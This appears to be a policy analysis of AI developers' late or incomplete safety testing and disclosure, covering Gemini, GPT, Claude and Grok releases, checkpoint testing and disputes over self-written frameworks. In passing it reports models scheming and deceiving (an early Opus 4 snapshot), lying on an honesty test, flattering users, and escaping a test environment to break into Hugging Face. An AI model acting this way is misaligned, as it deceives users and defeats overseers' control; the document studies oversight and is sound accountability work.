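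Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one alert threshold, for giving attackers significant help with cyberattacks. On Google's main set of cyber challenges, it solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level but that later models might reach it in the foreseeable future, so it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. When Google updated the model in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests and again found the model below the critical level. The longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also recorded that the model had not reached any critical level.

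It is still unclear when Google ran these tests. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run its evaluations, including the Frontier Safety Framework tests, "prior to release". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, as updated on 9 May, omits that phrase and puts the framework tests in their own section. Google explains there that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may have changed the wording only because the card now covered two versions. But outsiders can't tell from the two cards whether Google finished the cyber tests before 25 March and published the results late, or finished the tests after the model was on sale.

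### The reaction to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Critics first objected to the missing card in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep even their basic transparency promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards.

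On 29 August 2025 a cross-party group of 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the first card had no substantive detail about outside testing. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name outside testers along with the dates of their tests.

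Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said that Gemini 2.5, like Google's other models, went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But Google told TIME that it gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, access only after releasing the model, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, details it had left out of its cards.

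The text of the commitments favours Google on lateness. The Seoul signatories promised to report publicly on their models but set no deadline, and the White House commitments set none either. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the late card broke only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It alleges an explicit violation only over Google's failure to say whether governments had taken part in testing, even after reporters asked.

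A fixed deadline would have settled the argument about whether Google was late. Google published its first model card 16 working days after release. The EU code of practice did not exist yet, but even its good-faith extension would have required the card a day earlier. The results on dangerous capabilities came after that first card.

### Cases from 2026

On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The upgraded version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When Gallagher's organisation asked for these evaluations, a spokesperson first said that those of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run further tests confirming that the upgrade was safe.

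A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published with the release, reports a full evaluation, carried out mainly in Deep Think mode. The model stayed below the alert thresholds in four of five fields. In the fifth, cybersecurity, it reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. When Google took running costs into account, Deep Think did considerably worse on the cyber tests than the ordinary mode. The jump in puzzle-solving therefore did not bring a similar jump in the ability to attack computers, but nobody outside Google could have known this on 12 February.

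Google had been more cautious with the original Deep Think, which it kept in safety testing while Gemini 3 Pro went on sale (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without publishing a separate system card for either. Mahajan and a colleague noticed the gap by accident, after running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper standard version (*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, 2026). The Pro model did much better, and they could find no published safety results to compare its score with.

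Mahajan and his colleague later corrected part of their argument. A Pro model is probably the standard model with extra computing power, used to work through a problem several times and choose the best answer. OpenAI had said with earlier releases that it considered the standard model's safety results a good guide to the Pro version. But when GPT-5 came close to the High threshold in biology, OpenAI ran the biology tests on the Pro setting as well, because extra computing power can raise scores. Mahajan argues that outsiders can't tell whether the company did the same for the later models. He and his colleague still thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI filters dangerous requests.

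The website gentic.news makes a weaker allegation against Anthropic. It argues that the company gave outside customers access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks before announcing the model publicly on 7 April 2026, and so before meeting its duty to publish a risk report. The charge depends on whether a limited research programme counts as public deployment, much as Google's defence depended on the word "experimental". The year's best-known dispute, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California law with GPT-5.3-Codex, concerns safeguards, not a late document. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

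### The delays compared

The table counts the gap from public release to the first safety document that covers the product.

| Product | Release | Safety document | Gap in days | Kind of lapse | Developer's explanation | What the document showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India | Before March 2023 | None for the test | – | Skipped review | Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 | – |
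| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | Late publication | No corners cut | Medium risk, within OpenAI's limit |
| Deep Research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 | Late publication | Rigorous testing already done | Medium risk, but close to High in biology |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025; danger results 28 April | 22; 34 | Late publication, possibly late tests | "Experimental" release | Cyber alert threshold reached, no critical level |
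| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | – | Disputed | "Not a frontier model" | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | Late publication | None given | No capability threshold in force at release |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | – | Disputed | For earlier Pro models: same underlying model | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 | Disputed: late publication or test on another version | Older evaluations applied, further tests done | Cyber alert threshold reached again, no critical level |
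| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | Disputed | For earlier Pro models: same underlying model | – |

Most of these explanations are about whether a promise applied, not why staff ran out of time. Google denied that an experimental release was a full one, and OpenAI denied that GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. Companies could make the same arguments about a reporting rule unless the law defined both terms. The parliamentarians defined deployment as the point when the public can use a model. That definition would have covered every release in the table, but it might not cover a private trial like the one alleged against Anthropic.

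### What the late documents disclosed

According to the four late documents from Google and OpenAI, no model crossed a danger threshold, and one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, triggered a new early warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same kind of alert threshold, but an earlier Google model had already done so. This count excludes Grok 4's card because xAI's safety framework was still a draft made up largely of placeholders when the model launched, so there was no working threshold to cross.

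The early warning lets companies and governments act before a dangerous model exists. Google used it to plan more frequent tests. If a regulator had received the warning at the same time, it could have asked how Google would protect the next model, but nobody outside the company could read the result until 28 April.

How the reporting rules would have treated Gemini 2.5 Pro depends partly on which threshold counts as a pass. Suppose the law required developers to publish test results at release and report lapses within 15 days. Under the strict rule, Google would have had to file a report by 9 April, 19 days before it published the results, and state whether the cyber tests were complete. Under the late-test exemption, if Google ran the cyber tests late, it would have had nothing to report about them if the pass mark was the critical level. If the pass mark was the alert threshold, the model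 failed and Google would have had to report.

In the clearest example of a crossed threshold, the developer had completed the test. In August 2025 xAI published a fuller framework, which barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. According to Gallagher, dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. A lapse report would not have covered this case, because xAI knew the result.

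### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Completed checks can also miss a fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had run its usual checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It had no launch test for flattery, and later admitted that it should have paid closer attention to the testers' doubts.

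Even the strictest reporting rule would have produced no report, because no scheduled check was missed. The fault came from a gap in the list of tests. Users found the fault within days, but it would be much harder to notice in ordinary use that a model had made a novice better able to build a biological weapon. The quick discovery in this case is therefore little reassurance about the dangers that frontier safety tests are meant to find.

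### Why these cases give no failure rate

Four documents are too few to support a reliable estimate, even if they were a random sample. If half of all models with late documents were past a danger threshold, four clean results in a row would still happen one time in 16. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, zero failures out of four is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

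The sample is also far from random. Journalists and campaigners notice when a famous model is released without a card. They are much less likely to notice a lapse at a small company, or a test that a developer finished late but described in a card published on time. The known cases therefore mostly involve late publication, the kind of lapse least connected to danger.

The developers also chose the tests, set the thresholds and wrote the documents. A company that found something alarming in a late test might withdraw the model or add safeguards without explaining why, and the case would never enter the record. The count also excludes GPT-4.1 and the two Pro models because no document exists for them. They might all be safe, but they are the models the public knows least about.

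An AI regulator would need a full list of late checks and their results to work out a failure rate. Mandatory reports gave the NRC such a list before 2001.

Even the number of releases is hard to determine. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study of whether regulation holds back launches, counted 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Dividing the known lapses by 375 would give a small but meaningless number, because many of those releases came before the companies had promised any safety reports, and nobody knows how many of the rest had a late test.

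### Studies of compliance

Researchers have studied whether companies keep their promises in general, or how much their reports contain. No published study appears to measure how many days pass between a model's release and the publication of its system card.

The broadest of these studies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), assessed companies against the eight commitments of 2023. The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average and OpenAI scored 83 per cent, according to a summary in the Longterm Wiki. In 2025 OpenAI also published the Deep Research card late and released GPT-4.1 without one, so a company can score well overall and still lapse on particular models.

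*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but they were generally weak on examples of the test material and on the methods used to draw out a model's full ability. Readers who don't know those methods can't judge how far to trust a good score, even if the developer publishes it promptly. Journalists made a similar complaint about Meta's Llama 4, whose model card was about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

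Safety reports are scarcer for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with limited supervision. Researchers found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents they examined, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. These figures measure missing disclosure, which is a lapse only if the developer had promised to disclose.

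The closest thing to a compliance rate comes from a count under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 published summaries and 20 models that the researchers thought should have had one. If they are right, about a third of the required summaries were missing (20 ÷ 59 ≈ 34 per cent). The researchers could attempt this count because the law specifies who must publish and by when. The count covers only training-data summaries, so it doesn't show how many developers finished their safety tests on time.

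## Whether a test on an earlier version counts

Developers argue that a safety test on an earlier version of a model counts if little has changed since. Their critics reply that outsiders cannot check how much has changed, and that a small change can alter the result. A reporting rule would catch fewer lapses if developers could always rely on a test of an earlier version, because they would never have to report that they tested the wrong one.

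### What changes between versions

Further training changes a model's weights. It may only improve how well the model follows instructions or formats its answers, but a model needs those skills to pass a test of dangerous capabilities. Suppose staff test whether a model can break into a computer by typing commands. A model that chooses the right attack but formats the commands wrongly will fail. A few more weeks of training may correct the formatting, so that the model can carry out the attack.

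Training can also shift how readily a model refuses harmful requests, in either direction. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research group FAR.AI tested whether leading models would try to talk people into extreme positions, and found that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. A developer may also loosen a separate safeguard, such as a filter on questions about weapons, because it blocks too many innocent users. Earlier jailbreak tests would then overstate the protection.

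New tools and longer thinking time can raise a model's abilities without any change to the weights. A model that can only describe a cyberattack in text may be able to carry it out when given a terminal. Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. In 2025 Google's Deep Think mode scored 34.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 21.6 per cent for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind treated the mode as different enough to need its own document, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

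### OpenAI's near-final checkpoints

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2024), the company tested the released version for refusals, jailbreaks and several other safety problems. But it ran the Preparedness Framework tests on a "near-final" checkpoint, and outside red-teamers also worked on that checkpoint. OpenAI reasoned that both versions had the same base model and that the later training had brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formats. It therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

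OpenAI added this explanation to the card on 19 December, two weeks after the release and two days after launching an improved o1 that the card does not cover.

Readers noticed that o1 scored below its own preview version on some tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that staff had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that he asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer by 13 December. He went through the card section by section and still could not work out what OpenAI had tested. He assumed that the refusal tests also came from another version, which OpenAI's later note contradicts.

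OpenAI's reason for carrying the results over is weaker than it appears. METR, one of the outside testers, estimated that about 70 per cent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. If a model fails mainly because it handles tools and instructions badly, training it to follow instructions better is the kind of change most likely to raise its score.

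This doesn't show that o1 was dangerous. OpenAI had rated it medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Its framework allowed the release of models rated medium. Mowshowitz thought the final model might deserve medium in more categories but would have been surprised by a high rating.

OpenAI did better with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It ran most of the tests on the launched version and carried over earlier results only for the red-teaming and two persuasion tests that used human participants. The system card identifies and explains these exceptions. Tests with human participants are among the slowest to repeat, so this was a sensible place to save time.

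The practice drew wider attention in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but days with o3. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

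The newspaper also described a much larger gap between versions. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially trained copies of its models, which can show what a determined attacker might achieve. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. In o3-mini's safety report, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after such training, but gave no comparable result for newer models. The defence that two checkpoints are nearly identical does not apply here, because GPT-4o and o3-mini are different models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires this kind of training in tests, and that it documents its methods openly.

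### A warning about a version nobody released

The earlier version can also be the more dangerous one. In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo found the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it "schemes and deceives at such high rates" (quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*).

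Anthropic published this advice along with its response. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour. The company attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful system prompts, which are the standing instructions a business gives a model. Many of Apollo's tests use such prompts to push a model towards a goal, and Anthropic had not yet fixed this weakness in the version Apollo received.

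Anthropic's own staff did test the final model. According to a passage quoted by Gruber (2025), they tested throughout the later training and reported on both the final version and earlier trends. They found little evidence of systematic deception or hidden goals in any snapshot. But a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive that warning and not bring Apollo back for the final evaluations. The contributor considered companies that admit no such risks far worse.

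If the fix worked, Apollo's result made the released version of Opus 4 look more dangerous than it was. The public had to take Anthropic's word that it did, because Anthropic both made the fix and checked it. The obvious way to confirm the fix would have been for Apollo to run the same tests again.

### The Deep Think upgrade

Google first said that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations covered the Deep Think upgrade of 12 February 2026. Mowshowitz concludes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, as Gallagher does, that the upgrade actually ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. He also reports that Google corrected its position to say that the upgrade did not trigger its Frontier Safety Framework, although the company had run extra tests.

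The earlier Deep Think preview is a fairer baseline for the upgrade's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode, which critics usually use. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that the preview scored 45.1 per cent at about 100 times the cost of the ordinary mode. If Mowshowitz is right about the underlying model, the four scores separate the effect of the new model from that of the longer thinking time.

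| ARC-AGI-2 score | Ordinary mode | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% (preview) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

In the ordinary mode, moving to the new model added 46 percentage points, and Deep Think then added 7.5 more. Most of the improvement therefore came from the change of model, which Google had left out of its first answer.

The full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro found changes that did not show up in the older results. On a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also solved three tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently. Its cyber abilities also rose, but its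 ability to change people's beliefs through manipulation did not. Google found that the model had not crossed a critical capability level in any field, so the earlier conclusion still held, although several of the measurements behind it were out of date.

Google argues that it can carry results over because of the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical levels, which it calls a "safety buffer". But Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. That used up the buffer in that field, so Google needed fresh results before releasing the upgrade. Its extra tests may have provided them, but it published no results on 12 February.

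Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on different grounds while people still thought the upgrade ran on the old model. He argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power a user applies to each question, so anyone willing to pay for enough of it could build a system around Gemini 3 Pro that outperformed Deep Think. In his view, developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per task when they first release it, and a later thinking mode would then add little new risk.

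Mowshowitz replied that this still requires a test. If outsiders can build an equally good system, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one from the start, and if Google's system is better than theirs, it needs its own test. He added that much of the difficulty in using extra computing power is working out how to use it well, so a ready-made mode gives a malicious user a real advantage.

### When developers promise to test again

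Frameworks differ on when a company must repeat its tests. OpenAI must do so after a significant change in use or an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google tests at fixed intervals. The framework in force when it upgraded Deep Think also required tests after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. Google has since issued a new version, dated 17 April 2026 on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.

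Anthropic has relied more on a schedule, first with evaluations at fixed intervals and now with periodic Risk Reports. The EU code of practice and California's SB 53 instead tie their duties to a model's release. In California, this includes the release of a "substantially modified" model.

A fixed testing schedule is easy to enforce, but a company can release several models between two test dates. A trigger based on capability follows the danger more closely, but staff have to test the new version to know whether its capabilities have jumped. The company also has to decide how large a jump is "material". Google, for example, doubled a score on a well-known reasoning test and still concluded that its framework did not apply.

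Some developers already test minor updates in detail. When Anthropic updated Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it published a short *System Card Addendum* (2025) covering refusals, child safety, computer misuse, alignment and its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations. By 2026 updates were arriving faster. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 by six weeks and came with a 244-page system card. Frequent releases therefore don't prevent developers from documenting each version, although a long card does not prove that staff ran every test on the final weights.

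### What 300 clean prompts prove

Suppose a developer sends 300 harmful requests to a checkpoint and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

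(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The developer can therefore say with reasonable confidence that this version fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. This applies only to prompts drawn independently from the same pool as the test prompts. An attacker will look for other kinds of prompt and can keep trying. Even at a 1 per cent failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

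The calculation also gives no limit on the next version's failure rate. To apply the result to new weights, the developer has to assume that the rate has hardly changed. The original 300 prompts provide no evidence about that, so the developer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of what the extra training did or a repeat of the test.

The next table shows what repeating the test would add. The middle column gives the upper limit if the new version refuses every prompt. The last column gives the chance that the repeat reveals at least one failure if further training has raised the true failure rate to 3 per cent.

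| Prompts repeated on the new version | Upper limit after a clean run | Chance of catching a 3% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |

Repeating the test with 100 prompts would catch this deterioration 95% of the time, with a third of the original effort. With only 30 prompts, the test would miss it 40% of the time. The developer should also use fresh prompts from the same pool, because it may have trained the new version on the prompts that caused trouble before, and a model can learn to refuse particular questions without becoming safer in general.

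An automated test set of this size costs little to rerun. The arithmetic is much less helpful for a laboratory study with 20 volunteers or a month of expert red-teaming. A developer cannot repeat these tests for every update, so it has the best reason to carry over their results.

### The developers' case for carrying results over

If only tests on the final weights counted, a company would have to repeat its tests after every correction. If it found a weakness in the last week of testing, it would have to either delay the release to repeat them all or ship the model with the weakness. OpenAI says it constantly makes small improvements, and it updated o1 12 days after release, which is less time than a round of expert testing can take.

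Early testing also has benefits that a strict rule might eliminate. Apollo examined Opus 4 while Anthropic could still change it, and found a problem that Anthropic says it later fixed. An outside tester who sees only the finished model has less time to study it and less chance of influencing it. If early tests did not count under the law, developers might bring in outside testers later, or not at all.

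Developers can also argue that a safety test needs to establish less than a benchmark does. Roon wrote that Preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show its exact abilities. If a checkpoint is far from being able to help anyone build a weapon, a few weeks of training in formatting will hardly close the gap. The argument is sound when the gap is large and the test measured it well. It is much weaker near a threshold, because OpenAI treats these test results as only a lower bound on what a model can do.

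### When an earlier test should count as missed

A workable rule would accept the earlier test if the developer could show four things by release day:

- It has named the version that staff tested and listed every later change to the weights, safeguards, tools and thinking time.
- Staff have repeated a sample of the test, or a closely related automated one, on the released version in the strongest setting that customers can use.
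- The score has moved by no more than a margin that the developer wrote down before the repeat, and it remains below the framework's warning level.
- The earlier test did not end in a failure or a serious warning. If it did, the testers have repeated it in full.

Otherwise, the check would count as missed. The sample has to be able to detect the effects of the change, unlike the post-maintenance test in the NRC's example, which could not reveal a wrongly assembled component. If a developer has added a web browser, staff should repeat tasks that use one. A new base model would need the full set of tests, because its developer has little basis for assuming that any earlier score still applies.

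The table applies this rule to the four releases, using what each company has made public.

| Release | Test on an earlier version | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Preparedness tests and outside red-teaming | No. OpenAI named the versions two weeks late and reported no repeat of the Preparedness tests |
| o3-mini | Red-teaming and two persuasion tests | Probably. OpenAI named the exceptions and ran its other tests on the launched version |
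| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo's tests for scheming | No. They ended in a warning, and Apollo apparently did not repeat them |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | Evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro | Not by themselves. Google's extra tests might have been enough, but it published none of them by release |

If a test on an earlier version does not count, the developer has missed a check only if it had promised to test the final version or the law required it to. Anthropic would have missed a check on Opus 4 only if it had committed to an outside test of the final model. OpenAI's case is clearer because the o1 tests were part of its own framework.

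The late-test exemption would be hard to apply to such a lapse. To qualify, OpenAI would have had to run the Preparedness tests on the version of o1 it released on 5 December, even though it had launched a newer one by 17 December.

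## Whether a developer can breach rules it writes itself

OpenAI wrote the framework under which it decided that earlier test results still applied to the released version of o1. Opponents of lapse reports could argue more generally that a company that writes its own safety rules, interprets them and can change them at any time may have no requirement fixed enough to miss. If every missed promise had to be reported, the company could also respond by promising less.

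Developers can clearly breach some of their own rules. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished an evaluation three days late, although it considered its rule on the interval between evaluations ambiguous. Cases are harder to judge when a company and its critics disagree about what a promise means or covers.

### Licence conditions and company frameworks

An AI developer can drop a test from its framework without asking anyone, whereas a nuclear plant operator needs the NRC's approval to drop a required test from the plant's technical specifications. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and has changed it substantially since the first version.

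In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version has no medium rating. OpenAI can now release a model rated High if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no numerical threshold.

The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o higher for persuasion than for any other risk, but it can now release a model without testing for persuasion and still comply with the framework. OpenAI explained that many persuasion risks need solutions across society and don't fit its definition of severe harm. Those may be good reasons, but OpenAI didn't need approval from anyone outside the company to make the change.

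Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Unlike a nuclear plant's limits, OpenAI's requirements can therefore loosen because of what another company does, and a release that would breach the framework in March could comply with it in April.

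### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model to pass all three of the company's warning thresholds for cyberattacks. On the most realistic of the three tests, a set of multi-step attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability in cybersecurity but could not rule it out. It therefore treated the model as High, which it had not done with any earlier model.

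That rating triggers several safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. One is protection against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging the company's research. The framework lists risks in one column of a table and safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires this protection for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model and sets no other condition.

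The risk column is narrower. In it, OpenAI warns that a model able to escape its technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk, if it has this ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The dispute was over whether this condition also limits the safeguard in the next column.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy and therefore did not require the safeguards. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

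Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the required protection (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

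OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process, and that substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy.

Outside readers mostly sided with the watchdog. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, one side of the dispute. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more independent evidence because it was written when the 2025 version came out, before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Like the critics, it listed protection against misalignment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but it added the word "probably".

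The critics have the stronger reading. OpenAI wrote some conditions into the safeguards column, such as the one about large-scale internal use, and could have written this one there too. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments the company can use to show that a misaligned model would do no harm. This suggests OpenAI was supposed to make the argument in a Safeguards Report and have its advisers review it, rather than use it to skip the report. In OpenAI's favour, the condition appears beside the risk the safeguard is meant to reduce.

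It was also uncertain how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the cyber tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. OpenAI concluded that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure this reliably, whereas it assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out.

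OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. If the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it, so whether it breached its own rules depends almost entirely on how one reads the table.

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling appears to have followed. A duty to report lapses would not have helped if OpenAI could apply its own reading of the rule, because on that reading it had missed nothing. If the law had required companies to report in cases of doubt, as the NRC tells nuclear plants to do, OpenAI could have sent the regulator its note on the ambiguity, and an official could have decided what the rule meant.

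### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50 per cent limit

A precise numerical limit does not always prevent such disputes. xAI set a limit of 50 per cent on lying in the MASK honesty test. Grok Code Fast 1's reported rate was 71.9 per cent, but xAI argued that the limit did not cover a coding model.

This account comes from Gallagher, whose group has campaigned on the case. If it is right, the important question is when xAI decided to exempt coding models. An exemption written before the test would have been part of the rule, but a company that could announce one after a bad score could excuse any model by calling it a special type. A regulator could tell when an exemption was made if developers had to list, before testing, the models each limit applies to.

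xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent on the same test, according to Gallagher. A result one point below the limit may reflect real progress on honesty, or training aimed at the test. The score alone cannot show which.

### Whether an OpenAI model was "Critical"

In July 2026 the argument was over how to classify two OpenAI models. OpenAI had disclosed that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Several experts thought this put at least one of them at the Critical level, where OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

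The framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this the plain reading but saw room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have covered "all severity levels". Covering them all might require, for example, an attack that takes control of a computer's operating system.

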